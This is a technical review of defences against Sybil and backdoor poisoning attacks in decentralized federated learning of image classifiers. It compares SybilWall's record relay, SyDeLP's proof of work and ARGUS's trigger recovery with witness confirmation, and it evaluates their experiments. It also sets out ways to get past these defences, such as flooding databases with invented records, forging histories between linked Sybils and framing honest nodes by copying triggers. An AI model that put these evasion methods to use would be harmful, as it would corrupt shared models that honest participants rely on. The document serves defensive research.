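Fading would make missing some Sybils less harmful, but it does not make nearby records better evidence. A node needs to expose the Sybil among its direct neighbours, and a sufficiently recent matching record from the far side of the network is as useful for that as one from two links away. In a sparse attack, all the matching records come from far away, so the draw is less likely to select them. The design therefore depends on sparse attacks doing little harm.

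Pan and Tang built such fading into their model as a constant rate of decay, whereas Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DICE*, derive it from the training steps. They estimate how much one batch of training data at one node affects the loss at another node several links away. For each path between the two, they multiply the averaging weights along the path by a factor $I-\eta H$ for each later training step. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. They conclude that influence decays exponentially with each link, but they compared their estimate with the true effect only for direct neighbours.

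If every node has eight neighbours and weights all nine models equally, the averaging weights in this formula multiply to only 1/729 along a single path of three links, but many paths can join the same two nodes. With equal weights on such a graph, averaging spreads a deviation over more nodes without changing its total. Only training on clean data, which the training factors represent, removes the deviation, and only in directions where the deviation raises the loss on those data.

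This is a particular problem with backdoors. Werthenbach and Pouwelse point out that no honest node has training examples that counteract the trigger, so honest training may barely weaken a backdoor. In addition, Zhu and colleagues follow a batch that a node uses once, whereas an attacker can inject poison every round.

Experiments suggest that attacks do fade as they spread, but that an attacker can get around this. Gabrielli and Tolomei saw a backdoor fade on a ring, but in their other networks it could still reach, at substantial strength, honest nodes with no malicious neighbour. On random geometric graphs, placing the malicious nodes well also strengthened an attack that pushed all models in one direction. Honest nodes lost 20.8 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 15.2 under random placement.

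*Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025) tests a strategy that spreads attackers out. The strategy assigns each node a surrounding region and repeatedly picks the node whose region overlaps least with those of the attackers already chosen. On geometric graphs with one-way links, 25 nodes and 20% attackers, honest nodes' accuracy on images of clothing fell to 20.6%, compared with 21.4% under random placement and 34.3% when attackers were picked by a measure of centrality, which can cluster them together.

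The large gap between spread-out and central attackers is consistent with the idea that distance protects honest nodes. The small gap between spread-out and random attackers shows that the advantage of spreading attackers out can be small. Measured by accuracy lost over the whole of training, spreading them out did 17% and 22% better than random placement at two of the three link densities tested, and about 2% worse at the third. The differences between strategies were also smaller with non-IID data. These attacks aimed to degrade accuracy, and the honest nodes in both sets of experiments had no defence, so the results don't show how well SybilWall would perform.

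They bear on SybilWall's assumption because its threat model has the attacker spread out. Werthenbach and Pouwelse use a clustering algorithm to place attack edges far from each other but close to as many honest nodes as possible. If two Sybils are attached to honest nodes A and B, which are four links apart, every node on the path between them is within two links of A or B. Poison moves every round, so it reaches all of them within a few rounds. But to expose the Sybil at A, the other Sybil's record has to travel from B to A, and each of the four nodes that send it on has to draw it at random. In the worked example, its chance in a single draw would be 4.2% at B, 1.9% at the next node and 0.8% at the one after that.

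### Pushing records instead of answering requests

In SybilWall, nodes push records to their neighbours instead of waiting for requests. Werthenbach and Pouwelse give two reasons for this design. First, a node requesting records might have to contact a distant node that is offline or in a private network outsiders cannot reach, whereas a pushed record keeps circulating after its source has gone. Second, requests would make it easy for attackers to manipulate their histories so that Sybils look more diverse.

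The second reason holds when an honest node is the first to relay the record. A Sybil that gets a direct request could make up a new history and sign it. Honest neighbours relay the history from which they computed the Sybil's model, so the attacker cannot change that history without also changing the model they average. But two linked Sybils can get around this if one signs a made-up history and the other pushes it. The database rules don't compare different histories that a node has signed for the same round.

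Pouwelse had argued for the opposite choice, pulling, in another setting. *G-Rank* (Gold and Pouwelse, 2023) describes a music search engine without a server, in which users' devices share logs of the results people clicked. Gold and Pouwelse argue that pulling is safer because each node controls how fast it receives information, while pushing lets attackers insert false logs at will. To test this, they ran the same Sybil attack under both designs, with 10 attackers joining 100 honest nodes. In the push version, however, attackers could send to two nodes at a time and honest nodes to only one, so the test does not separate the effect of pushing from the effect of attackers sending more.

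SybilWall limits each link to one relayed record per round, so a node with eight neighbours receives at most eight per round. A false record also does less direct harm than a false click log, because the record never enters the average.

But an attacker can still fill the database slowly. Suppose a Sybil pushes the record of a new invented node to its neighbour every round. After 100 rounds, the neighbour in the worked example has 100 extra entries at distance 2, which is the correct distance for invented nodes linked to that Sybil. The chance of drawing a particular record at distance 1 then falls from 4.2% to 1.4%. The attack follows the message format and forges no honest node's signature, and SybilWall's threat model allows unlimited identities.

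Peer sampling, in which nodes exchange addresses to learn about random other nodes, has a similar problem. *RAPTEE* (2022) describes limits on pushes that prevent an attack on all honest nodes at once but do not stop attackers from flooding a chosen target. Pulling is not safe either, since even an honest node's answer may include attackers' addresses. *Hopper* (2026) describes an attack that uses both pushes and pulls, in which attackers spread their addresses evenly through pushes and answer every request with only attackers' addresses. SybilWall's pushes have the same weakness as pull answers, because honest nodes pass on records they got from others.

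### Random choice or sending everything

The node in the worked example has 67 records to share with its neighbour. Sending them all would put 67 model-sized objects in each message, many of which the neighbour would already have. Sending one randomly drawn record keeps the message size constant however large the database grows.

With weighted random choice, delivery is no longer certain. *Formal Model-Driven Analysis of Resilience of GossipSub to Attacks from Misbehaving Peers* (2022) compares GossipSub with flooding, in which nodes send every message over all possible paths. Flooding is the only protocol that guarantees delivery whenever some path is free of attackers, but it creates heavy traffic even when nobody is attacking. Under SybilWall, a record can repeatedly go unselected even when there is a path of honest nodes to the node that needs it.

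A node could also save traffic by sending its records in a fixed rotation, so that each of the 67 goes out once every 67 rounds. With random draws, there is a 57% chance that a node still hasn't sent a particular distance-3 record to a given neighbour after 67 rounds. A simple rotation would lose the preference for nearby records, but a node could keep it by giving them more turns.

Older research on gossip protocols supports favouring what is nearby, but its reasons only partly apply to SybilWall. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (1989) studied servers on Xerox's internal network that contacted each other at random to exchange updates. When servers favoured nearby partners, updates spread nearly as fast as when partners were chosen uniformly at random, and each link carried less traffic. In SybilWall, distance affects which record a node sends, not whom it contacts.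 Every message crosses one link and is about the same size whichever record it contains, so favouring nearby records saves no traffic.

*Spatial gossip and resource location protocols* (2004) starts from the idea that news often matters most to nodes near its source. With its protocols, the time for news to reach a node at distance $d$ grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of $d$, however large the network is, whereas with flooding it grows in proportion to $d$. SybilWall cannot match this speed, because its records cross at most one link per round and so need at least $d$ rounds to travel that far. The paper's assumption about which nodes need the news most also may not hold for SybilWall, since a new Sybil record may matter most to a distant node if that node is linked to a Sybil that no nearby record matches.

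One compromise is to follow GossipSub, which sends short descriptions of messages to a limited number of peers and delivers full messages only to those that need them. A SybilWall node could send its neighbour a list of the nodes and rounds it has records for, and the neighbour could ask for a record it lacks. This would avoid sending records the neighbour already has. It would also avoid much of the trouble that Werthenbach and Pouwelse see in requests, because the answer would come from a neighbour's database rather than from the distant node. A Sybil neighbour could still leave incriminating records off its list, but it can already decline to relay them under the random draw.

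## Tests of the relay against Sybil poisoning

Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall on simulated networks for Werthenbach's 2023 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. They compared it with five other ways of combining models and varied the number of Sybils, the data and the attack. They never tested SybilWall without the relay, so readers have to infer the relay's contribution from experiments designed for other purposes.

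### Dense, distributed and sparse attacks

In the threat model, the attacker can create any number of Sybils and link them to any honest nodes. It poisons only its own training data and reaches other nodes only through the normal exchange of models. Werthenbach and Pouwelse also assume that Sybils send very similar models, that every node sends the same model to all its neighbours, and that each honest node has at least one honest neighbour. The last assumption rules out eclipse attacks, in which all of a node's neighbours are Sybils.

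Another assumption is that the number of links per node is capped. This limits the influence of a single identity, but an attacker with unlimited identities can get around the cap by adding Sybils.

The attack-edge density $\phi$ is the average number of attack edges per honest node. The attacker spreads these edges evenly, so each honest node gets $\phi$ of them, rounded up or down. If $\phi$ is not a whole number, a clustering algorithm decides which nodes get the extra edge. Werthenbach and Pouwelse distinguish three attacks by density, and they expect a different mechanism to deal with each:

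| Attack | Density | Sybil neighbours of an honest node | Expected protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | $\phi\ge 2$ | At least two | Similarity among direct neighbours |
| Distributed | $\epsilon<\phi<2$ | At most one, for at least some nodes | Relayed records |
| Sparse | $\phi\le\epsilon$ | Usually none | Fading of the poison with distance |

The relay is therefore aimed at distributed attacks. The boundary $\epsilon$ between distributed and sparse attacks has no stated value.

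### The simulated network

The default network had 99 honest nodes with at most eight links each, a relay parameter $\lambda$ of 0.8 and an attack-edge density of 1. In every round, each node trained for ten passes over its own data. The data were strongly non-IID because the experimenters split each class among the nodes using a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 0.1, which leaves most of a class with a few nodes.

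The tests used four image datasets. The model for handwritten digits (MNIST) and images of clothing (FashionMNIST) was a single softmax layer with 7,850 parameters. For colour photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN), it was LeNet-5, an early neural network with about 60,000 parameters.

The Sybils used either label flipping or a backdoor. Werthenbach and Pouwelse define the backdoor attack as one in which the attacker puts the trigger on all of its training images and gives them all the target label. Training without clean examples may have made the Sybils' models easier to detect than those of attackers who poison only some of their images, like those in the experiments by Pham and colleagues.

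After each averaging step, the experimenters measured accuracy and attack success rate and averaged both over the honest nodes. The attack success rate includes test images that already belong to the target class, so with ten equally common classes, an accurate model without a backdoor would score about 10%, not zero.

The default density, $\phi=1$, is a fairly easy test for the relay. It gives 99 attack edges, so the attacker needs at least 13 Sybils. Every honest node has exactly one Sybil neighbour and cannot find a match for it among its other neighbours. But each of those neighbours also has a Sybil neighbour, and if that is a different Sybil, its record can reach the node in one relay step.

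In the earlier worked example, a record at distance 1 had a 4.2% chance of being drawn for a given message. If a node has seven honest neighbours, each linked to a Sybil other than the node's own, it has a 26% chance of receiving a matching record in each round and a 95% chance within ten rounds. If only one of the seven is linked to a different Sybil, reaching 95% takes about 70 rounds. The label-flipping runs on the four datasets lasted 300 rounds and the backdoor runs 1,450, long enough to reach 95% in either case.

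### Comparisons with other defences

The comparison used FashionMNIST and densities of 1 and 4. The alternatives were:

- FedAvg, which averages all models without a defence
- FoolsGold, applied by each node to its own neighbourhood
- Krum, which keeps only the model closest to its nearest fellows
- Multi-Krum, which averages several such models
- Median, which takes the middle value of each parameter

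At a density of 4, most of the alternatives failed. Each honest node had four Sybil neighbours, which is at least half of its neighbourhood if the cap of eight links includes attack edges. A median or Krum filter cannot be expected to work against that many attackers. Neither attack affected FoolsGold or SybilWall. Since FoolsGold does not use relayed records, this result supports the similarity test but gives no evidence for the relay.

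At a density of 1, SybilWall had the highest accuracy under label flipping. It also limited the attack, as did some of the alternatives. The backdoor's success rate started low and rose throughout training. Werthenbach and Pouwelse acknowledge that SybilWall was not the best in every scenario, but claim that it was the only method always among the best. This is an advantage for a node that does not know how many Sybils it faces.

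Of the methods tested, FoolsGold is the most similar to SybilWall without a relay, but the two also score models differently. A node running SybilWall always gives its own model full weight, so a single Sybil neighbour can never supply more than half of the average. Under FoolsGold, a node's own model can lose its weight because it resembles an honest neighbour's, and the Sybil's share can then be much larger. SybilWall could therefore outperform FoolsGold at a density of 1 even if no relayed record exposed a Sybil.

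### Fewer Sybils did more damage

On MNIST, Werthenbach and Pouwelse varied the density of attack edges from 0.1 to 2. Accuracy hardly changed, but both attacks became less successful as the density rose. Without a defence, more attack edges would be expected to make the attacks more successful, because they bring in more poisoned updates. They conclude that SybilWall makes additional Sybils counterproductive for the attacker.

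This trend is the thesis's best evidence for the relay. At densities up to 1, no honest node has two Sybil neighbours, so comparing direct neighbours cannot find a matching pair. If attack success falls within that part of the range, relayed records are the most likely reason, because more Sybils mean more matching records closer by. However, Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe the trend only for the whole range, and above a density of 1 some nodes have two Sybil neighbours. Another possible explanation is that an honest neighbour that has absorbed a lot of poison comes to resemble the Sybil, so the similarity test could penalize the Sybil without any relayed record.

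At a density of 0.1, the attacker has ten attack edges and may need only two Sybils. Werthenbach and Pouwelse rely on honest training to contain such a sparse attack, but attacks on SybilWall succeeded more often at lower densities. An attacker who can choose the density would therefore choose a low one. The comparison with other defences covers only densities of 1 and 4, so it leaves out the attacks that worked best against SybilWall.

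### Label flipping faded while backdoors grew

In the same MNIST runs, label flipping became less successful as training went on. Werthenbach and Pouwelse attribute this to the relay, which lets nodes accumulate records of distant nodes and so get better at recognizing Sybils among their neighbours.

That is plausible, but label flipping could fade for other reasons. Longer histories average out more of the random variation between batches, which makes Sybils easier to match even if no new records arrive. Honest nodes with correctly labelled examples of the two attacked classes also keep correcting the error. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, label flipping succeeded less as the data became more evenly distributed and more nodes had examples of those classes, which suggests that this correction matters. If only similarity detection mattered, uneven data should have helped the defence by making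 honest models less alike.

Backdoors test detection better, because honest nodes have no examples that correct them. The backdoor's success rate rose steadily over a long period on all four datasets. If SybilWall had given every Sybil a weight of zero, no new poison would have entered the honest models, and the rise should have stopped. It continued, so some of the Sybils' influence was still getting through even after hundreds of rounds of relaying.

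Werthenbach and Pouwelse point out that the backdoor grew much more slowly than with the alternatives. Accuracy levelled off well before the backdoor did on most datasets, so they suggest that nodes stop training once accuracy levels off. This could work for a model that is trained once, but not for a network that keeps learning from new data.

Model size may also affect the relay. Label flipping was generally more successful on the two datasets used with LeNet-5. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest that Sybils' histories from different rounds resemble each other less when a model has more parameters. This would weaken the relay more than the comparison of direct neighbours, because relayed records are always at least slightly out of date. However, the datasets differed along with the models, so model size may not explain the difference. Even LeNet-5 is tiny by current standards, and whether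 old records remain useful for large models is an open question.

### Adding a median or a Krum filter

Because SybilWall did not stop the backdoor, Werthenbach and Pouwelse tried three additions on SVHN, at the default density of 1. The first takes the median of the half of the models with the highest SybilWall scores. The second uses the scores as weights in a weighted median. The third uses Krum to exclude one model from the average.

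| Method | Accuracy | Resistance to the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SybilWall alone | Highest | Weakest |
| With Krum filter | Close to SybilWall alone | Better, but weakest of the three additions |
| With median | Lower, but well above the weighted median | About as strong as the weighted median |
| With weighted median | Lowest | Strongest |

All of the additions reduced attack success using only the models and scores a node already has, so SybilWall's own weighting had left a good deal of poison in the average that could have been removed. The experiment did not test the median without SybilWall. The median had already resisted attacks well at this density on FashionMNIST, so it is unclear how much the similarity scores and relayed records contributed to the combined result.

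The description of the Krum filter is also odd, because the filter gives zero weight to the model with the lowest Krum score. By the thesis's definition, that is the model closest to the others, and an outlier would have the highest score. Unless this is a slip in the text, the filter removed the most typical model in each neighbourhood, and a correct version might perform quite differently.

### An experiment to isolate the relay

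The thesis reports no run without the relay, no value of $\lambda$ other than 0.8 and no measurement of traffic. Biswas and colleagues did run this kind of test on ARGUS, by switching off the step in which nodes consult each other. An equivalent test of SybilWall would keep its scoring rule fixed and change only the records available for comparison:

- **No relay:** each node compares only its direct neighbours' histories.
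- **Weighted relay:** each node also receives records as in SybilWall, with several values of $\lambda$.
- **Even relay:** each node draws the records it sends with equal probability, whatever their distance.
- **Complete records:** each node receives every other node's current history in every round. This would be too expensive in practice, but it shows the most that a relay could achieve with this scoring rule.

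All versions should use the same graphs, data, random seeds and attack edges. Densities from 0.1 to 1 are the most informative, because at those densities a node cannot find a pair of Sybils among its neighbours. A density of 4 would serve as a control, because the relay should make little difference there.

To interpret the results, the experimenters should record attack success, the weight each node gives to its Sybil and honest neighbours, and the round in which the first matching record arrives. The scoring rule is at fault if Sybils keep their weight after a match arrives, and the relay is at fault if the match arrives late or never. The weights of honest neighbours would show how often an extra record leads a node to exclude one of them.

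Comparing the weighted relay with complete records would show how much random selection reduces protection. If the two perform about equally well and both beat the version without a relay, one record per message is enough. If complete records also fail to stop the backdoor, a faster relay would not help.

### SyDeLP and its proof-of-work alternative

No published follow-up appears to have run this experiment. The only later test of SybilWall is the spam-filter study by Mosqueda González and colleagues, who developed a competing protocol called SyDeLP. They object that SybilWall assumes attackers send similar models and that it assumes a permissioned network, where someone controls who may join. They are right about the similar models. The objection about permissioning is harder to reconcile with SybilWall's threat model, which allows unlimited Sybils, although Werthenbach and Pouwelse do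 suggest an invitation-only network as a way to guarantee each node an honest neighbour.

SyDeLP makes each Sybil require substantial computation instead of looking for similarities between Sybils. In each round, a participant must submit a proof of work along with its model. The proof comes from a verifiable delay function, a calculation whose steps must run one after another but whose result is quick to check. Its input includes the participant's public key and the hash of the latest block on a shared blockchain, so an attacker cannot reuse a proof for another Sybil or prepare it in advance.

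Verifier nodes collect all the models, discard those without a valid proof and filter the rest with Multi-Krum. A participant whose model passes the filter gains a point, and one whose model fails loses a point, down to a minimum of zero. Points reduce the work required in later rounds. With $c$ points, a participant has to do this fraction of the initial work:

$$f(c)=\left(\frac{T-a}{T-1}\right)^{c}$$

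Here $T$ is the number of rounds and $a\ge1$ sets how large the discount is. The formula is designed to withstand a patient attacker whose Sybils behave honestly at first to earn discounts, which free up computing power for more Sybils. An attacker with enough computing power for $P$ Sybils at the initial difficulty can have at most $aP$ by the end. With 100 rounds and $a=2$, a participant with 99 points does about 37% of the initial work, and an attacker that starts with 20 Sybils can reach 40. The system is safe as long as Multi-Krum can tolerate that many Sybils.

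Mosqueda González and colleagues did not test this mechanism in their experiments, leaving the blockchain and the patient attacker for future work. They kept the number of malicious nodes at 33 and set Multi-Krum to tolerate 40, so they were essentially comparing SybilWall with Multi-Krum given a suitable limit on the number of attackers. This Multi-Krum setup stayed close to the no-attack result in more scenarios than the other defences did. An extended version of their paper reports the same advantage on two datasets and four types of attack.

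SybilWall did poorly even though half of the scenarios used identical Sybils, which fit its assumptions. MAB-RFL, a federated learning defence in the same comparison, did well against the identical Sybils. Two of the three attacks, sending random parameters and reversing the direction of updates, aim to ruin the whole model, whereas SybilWall is designed for attacks with a particular target. The third attack was label flipping, which SybilWall had resisted in its original tests. The graph and settings are unknown, so the relay may have failed to deliver matching records, or the scoring rule may have failed to use them.

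Tertulino and colleagues tested a limit on identities together with a robust filter, but they used a central server, and credentials instead of proof of work. A blockchain registry admitted updates only from hospitals approved by a trusted issuer, and the server took the median of each parameter. The registry kept out all the Sybils, and the AUC stayed at 0.893 whether there were 5, 10 or 15. It was also 0.893 when the two largest approved hospitals flipped their labels. However, credentials require an issuer that everyone trusts, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse designed SybilWall for open networks that do not have one.

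## Asking a suspect's other neighbours for confirmation

In SybilWall, nodes continuously relay records about other nodes, whether or not anyone suspects those nodes. In ARGUS, the defence of Biswas and colleagues, a node asks for evidence only after its own test has flagged an update. It then asks witnesses, the sender's other neighbours, for the results of their own tests of the same model.

ARGUS compares what different receivers found in one sender's model, so it works even if that sender is the only attacker. A lone attacker escapes SybilWall, which compares the models of different senders. Attackers gain nothing by each using a different trigger against ARGUS, because all the witnesses in a query examine the same model.

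### Recovering a trigger from a model

ARGUS is designed to protect image classifiers from backdoors triggered by a small patch of pixels. A node doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's chosen label, so it tries to reconstruct a trigger for each label in turn. The method comes from *DeTrigger* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024), a defence for federated learning in which the server does the reconstruction.

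For a possible target label $y$ and an image $x$ of class $z$, the node computes the gradient

$$g_y(x,z)=\nabla_x\,[\,f(x)_y-f(x)_z\,]$$

where $f(x)_y$ is the model's score for label $y$. The gradient shows which changes to the pixels would do most to turn a $z$ into a $y$. The node averages it over its validation images of class $z$, picks the source class with the strongest average and uses that pattern as a first guess. It then refines the guess in three to five gradient steps and adds the result to its validation images. If the best trigger for any label makes the model give that label to more than a share $\gamma$ of the images, the node flags the update. Biswas and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5.

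Averaging helps because the parts of the gradient specific to one image tend to cancel out, while a planted trigger shifts every image's gradient in the same direction. Lee and colleagues showed this with ten small models trained on handwritten digits, five of them with a trigger of white bars in the top left corner. When they averaged the gradients over ten clean images, the bars were visible for all five backdoored models and none of the others.

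Nodes in the ARGUS experiments had at most one validation image per class, so the first average covers a single image and is noisy. Non-IID data add false alarms, because many different small changes can make the sender's model assign an image to the class that dominates the sender's data. The change a neighbour finds depends on its own images, so two neighbours of an honest node tend to recover unrelated patterns. If the backdoor is real, however, the model's parameters contain one particular pattern, and both neighbours recover some version of it.

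### Comparing two triggers

When node $i$ flags an update from node $j$, it queries each of $j$'s other neighbours as witnesses. Each witness replies with either the trigger it recovered from $j$'s model or "not suspicious". Node $i$ rejects the update only if at least $\kappa$ witnesses return a trigger whose similarity to $i$'s own trigger is $\xi$ or more.

Two versions of the same trigger can differ in brightness or by a few pixels, so comparing them pixel by pixel would be unreliable. The node instead averages each trigger over the colour channels, keeps the strongest 5% of pixels and computes the structural similarity of the two results, a measure from research on image quality. For triggers $a$ and $b$ within one window of the image, it is

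$$\frac{2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1}\;\times\;\frac{2\sigma_{ab}+C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the pixels in the window, $\sigma^2$ is their variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance between the two triggers. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fractions stable when a window is almost empty. The node centres a window about a third of the image wide on every pixel and averages this value over all the windows.

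### Setting the threshold before training

The threshold $\xi$ has to be high enough that two false alarms rarely match. Biswas and colleagues set it using simulated false alarms, without any training data or knowledge of the trigger. To simulate each false alarm, they fill a grid the size of the image with random noise, then blur it because the first layer of an image network combines neighbouring pixels. They compute the similarity between the two grids in each of 10,000 independent pairs and set $\xi$ at the 99th percentile. This takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor.

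| Dataset | Image size | Pixels kept | Mean similarity of simulated false alarms | $\xi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects, 10 classes) | 32 × 32 | 51 | 0.195 | 0.42 |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters, 62 classes) | 28 × 28 | 39 | 0.279 | 0.51 |
| TinyImageNet (objects, 200 classes) | 64 × 64 | 205 | 0.058 | 0.15 |

On CIFAR-10, the threshold separated real triggers from false alarms with little overlap, both when every node had similar data and when the data were non-IID. Most real triggers with low similarity came from early rounds, before the attackers had fully planted the backdoor.

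If false alarms were independent, 1% of pairs would match, so a node with two witnesses would wrongly reject at most about 2% of honest updates. The rate of wrongful rejection on CIFAR-10 was between 0.7% and 2.4% for eight different triggers, but on FEMNIST it was between 27% and 40%. Biswas and colleagues point to the higher similarity of simulated false alarms on FEMNIST, but the threshold of 0.51 already allows for that, so false alarms on FEMNIST are probably not independent. Handwritten characters have strokes in similar places, so witnesses with different images may still find the same way to turn one character into another. A neighbour that has rejected an honest node several times may also go on rejecting it automatically, which would raise the rate further.

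### One query with a lying witness

Suppose an attacker, S, has three neighbours. A and B are honest, and C is S's accomplice. One confirmation is enough ($\kappa=1$), and the threshold is 0.42. To keep the arithmetic short, each image has 100 pixels, each trigger keeps five pixels with a value of 1, and one window covers the whole image.

A recovers a trigger from S's model, finds that it works on eight of ten validation images, and queries B and C. B's trigger shares four of its five pixels with A's. Both triggers have a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0475, and their covariance is 0.04 − 0.0025 = 0.0375. The means are equal, so the first fraction is 1, and with $C_2=0.0009$ the similarity is

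$$\frac{2(0.0375)+0.0009}{2(0.0475)+0.0009}\approx 0.79$$

C lies and replies "not suspicious". B's confirmation is enough, so A rejects the update. With $\kappa=2$, C's lie would have saved it.

Now suppose S is honest and C tries to frame it. A has raised a false alarm, as nodes often do on non-IID data. B has raised one too, but its trigger shares only one pixel with A's, for a similarity of 0.17. C has no access to A's trigger, so it sends five random pixels. At least three must match A's to pass the threshold, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,700, so A almost certainly accepts S's update.

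C could do better than guess, however. It could first claim to suspect S itself and query A, which would reply with its own trigger. C could then answer A's query with A's own trigger, giving a similarity of exactly 1. The protocol as Biswas and colleagues describe it does not prevent this, and the lying witnesses in their experiments sent only random triggers. To prevent it, each node could send a hash of its trigger combined with a secret random number before any node reveals its trigger. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) takes a similar precaution with model updates by requiring nodes to commit to them before disclosing them.

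### How many witnesses should agree

$\kappa$ has to be low enough that honest witnesses can confirm an attack by themselves, and high enough that liars cannot frame anyone by themselves. Suppose the suspect has $d$ neighbours, of whom $b$ are malicious. Leaving out the honest node that asks, $d-b-1$ honest witnesses remain. To be safe against both kinds of lie, even from liars who can copy triggers, $\kappa$ has to satisfy

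$$b<\kappa\le d-b-1$$

This is possible only if $d\ge 2b+2$, so a suspect with one malicious neighbour needs at least four neighbours in total. Nodes in the main ARGUS experiments had three neighbours, with $\kappa=1$. Their protection against framing therefore depended on liars being unable to imitate a false alarm.

Biswas and colleagues assume that every node has at least $\kappa+1$ honest neighbours, which guarantees the second inequality but not the first. They also recommend setting $\kappa$ above the expected number of attackers. With two attackers among 16 nodes and three links per node, an honest node has 0.4 malicious neighbours on average, so $\kappa=1$ meets this recommendation. Some nodes still have a malicious neighbour.

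ARGUS also assumes that each node knows the graph up to distance two and can contact its neighbours' neighbours. A node that relied on the suspect for this information could be misled, since an attacker would leave out its honest neighbours and name accomplices. ARGUS has no check comparable to the protocol in *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026), which tests such claims. In that protocol, nodes start from the links they observe themselves, accept only signed and recent claims about other links, weigh witnesses' evidence for and against each claim, and lower their trust in sources that prove unreliable.

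Biswas and colleagues say that both the local test and the comparison can be replaced. Any replacement would need to produce findings that agree when the attack is real and differ when it is not. Pan and Tang, for example, stress-test models with private probes and score anomalies in their responses. Two nodes could exchange these scores, but two high scores might both reflect the same honest node's unusual data. A recovered trigger contains more detail than a score, so two matching triggers are less likely to be a coincidence.

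### From suspicion to ejection

Each node in ARGUS marks each neighbour as trusted, suspected or ejected. A neighbour starts as trusted and becomes suspected after two confirmed rejections in a row. The node then leaves the neighbour's updates out of the average, whatever the test finds. If the node confirms another rejection within the next three rounds, it ejects the neighbour permanently. Otherwise, the neighbour becomes trusted again.

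Ejecting a neighbour saves computing time because the node no longer tests that neighbour's models. The node keeps the last confirmed trigger so that it can still answer queries from other nodes. Each node decides only for itself, so an ejected node may keep its other links.

An honest node that absorbed the backdoor before its neighbours caught the attacker can be ejected too. Biswas and colleagues intend this, because such a node would keep spreading the backdoor for many rounds. Abed and colleagues object in general to permanently removing nodes on statistical evidence, because removing an honest node also removes its data. In PoCQ, small committees assess each update and publish the measurements behind every vote, so that any peer can recompute them. A node is removed permanently only if the published record proves that it broke the rules, and is suspended temporarily if its updates merely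 look unusual. ARGUS cannot provide such proof, because recovering a trigger depends on private validation images that other nodes cannot check.

### Results on three datasets

The main experiments used 16 nodes with three neighbours each. Two attackers put a small square in the bottom right corner of 25–30% of their training images and gave those images the target label. They shielded each other when queried and tried to frame honest nodes. The experiments measured attack success only on images that the model did not already assign to the target class, so a clean model scores close to zero, unlike in the SybilWall experiments.

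Each table cell gives the accuracy on clean images and then the attack success rate, both in per cent. The first row shows an ideal defence that is given the attackers' identities. A Dirichlet concentration $\alpha$ of 0.25 makes the CIFAR-10 data strongly non-IID.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, $\alpha=0.25$ | FEMNIST | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers known | 48.4 / 0.1 | 73.5 / 0.0 | 48.2 / 0.0 |
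| None | 35.3 / 78.0 | 69.4 / 99.8 | 28.3 / 46.9 |
| Clipping of large updates | 31.0 / 29.3 | 68.0 / 57.7 | 20.0 / 9.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 41.5 / 17.8 | 73.2 / 0.0 | 37.3 / 0.0 |
| ARGUS | 45.6 / 6.9 | 72.8 / 0.0 | 43.3 / 0.0 |

ARGUS clearly stopped most of the attack in every setting, with accuracy less than five points below that of the ideal defence. Its lead over Multi-Krum is less certain. On CIFAR-10, attack success against Multi-Krum had a standard deviation of 8.5 points over three runs, almost as large as the gap between the two methods. The six-point accuracy gap on TinyImageNet is more certain, since the standard deviations were 2.0 and 0.6. When all nodes had similar data, Multi-Krum matched ARGUS in accuracy and stopped slightly more of the attack.

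The attackers were also easier for Multi-Krum to detect because they ignored their neighbours' models to preserve the backdoor. This made their own models drift away from the rest, which is the kind of difference a distance-based filter detects.

### What confirmation adds

To isolate the effect of sharing, Biswas and colleagues ran a version in which nodes reject every update they flag, without asking anyone. On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=0.25$, these nodes rejected 82% of all updates, compared with 14% when nodes asked for confirmation. The lower figure is about right, because six of the 42 updates that honest nodes receive per round (14%) come from the attackers if the two attackers are not linked to each other.

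Local detection alone brought attack success close to zero, but its accuracy was 13 points below that of the ideal defence. Confirmation therefore helps mainly by clearing honest neighbours, whose updates a node would discard on its own, and does little to catch attackers. SybilWall uses evidence gossip differently, relaying records to expose attackers that a node would otherwise trust.

A second experiment varied the threshold $\xi$ on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha=0.5$. Nodes act on local detection alone at $\xi=0$ and have no defence at $\xi=1$.

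| $\xi$ | Updates rejected (%) | Attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7 | 1.1 | 45.3 |
| 0.27 | 37.7 | 1.5 | 44.1 |
| 0.42 | 13.3 | 2.9 | 54.2 |
| 0.57 | 11.4 | 5.7 | 55.3 |
| 0.72 | 8.4 | 47.7 | 50.9 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 79.0 | 45.0 |

Biswas and colleagues conclude that ARGUS tolerates moderate errors in the threshold. The table supports this for thresholds that are somewhat too high, but a threshold that was 0.15 too low lowered accuracy by ten points, about as much as omitting confirmation.

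The comparison probably overstates the benefit of confirmation a little. Biswas and colleagues chose a low $\gamma$ because the witnesses would filter out false alarms. A defence without witnesses would use a stricter local test, which they did not try.

### Triggers that move or change shape

Witnesses can agree only if they recover similar triggers from the same model, so an attacker might try to make the recovered triggers differ. Biswas and colleagues argue that this would require a weak or ambiguous backdoor, which would also be less effective. They tested attackers who moved their 3 × 3 square to a random place within a 16 × 16 region every round. Without a defence, the moving trigger succeeded 49.7% of the time, compared with 79.0% for a fixed one. With ARGUS, it succeeded 1.7% of the time, although nodes rejected fewer of the attackers' updates (72.9% instead of 82.8%).

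However, this trigger moves between rounds, and all the witnesses in a query examine the same model from the same round. The experiment doesn't test a single model designed to make different witnesses recover different patterns. The hash check described earlier would expose an attacker that sent each neighbour a different model.

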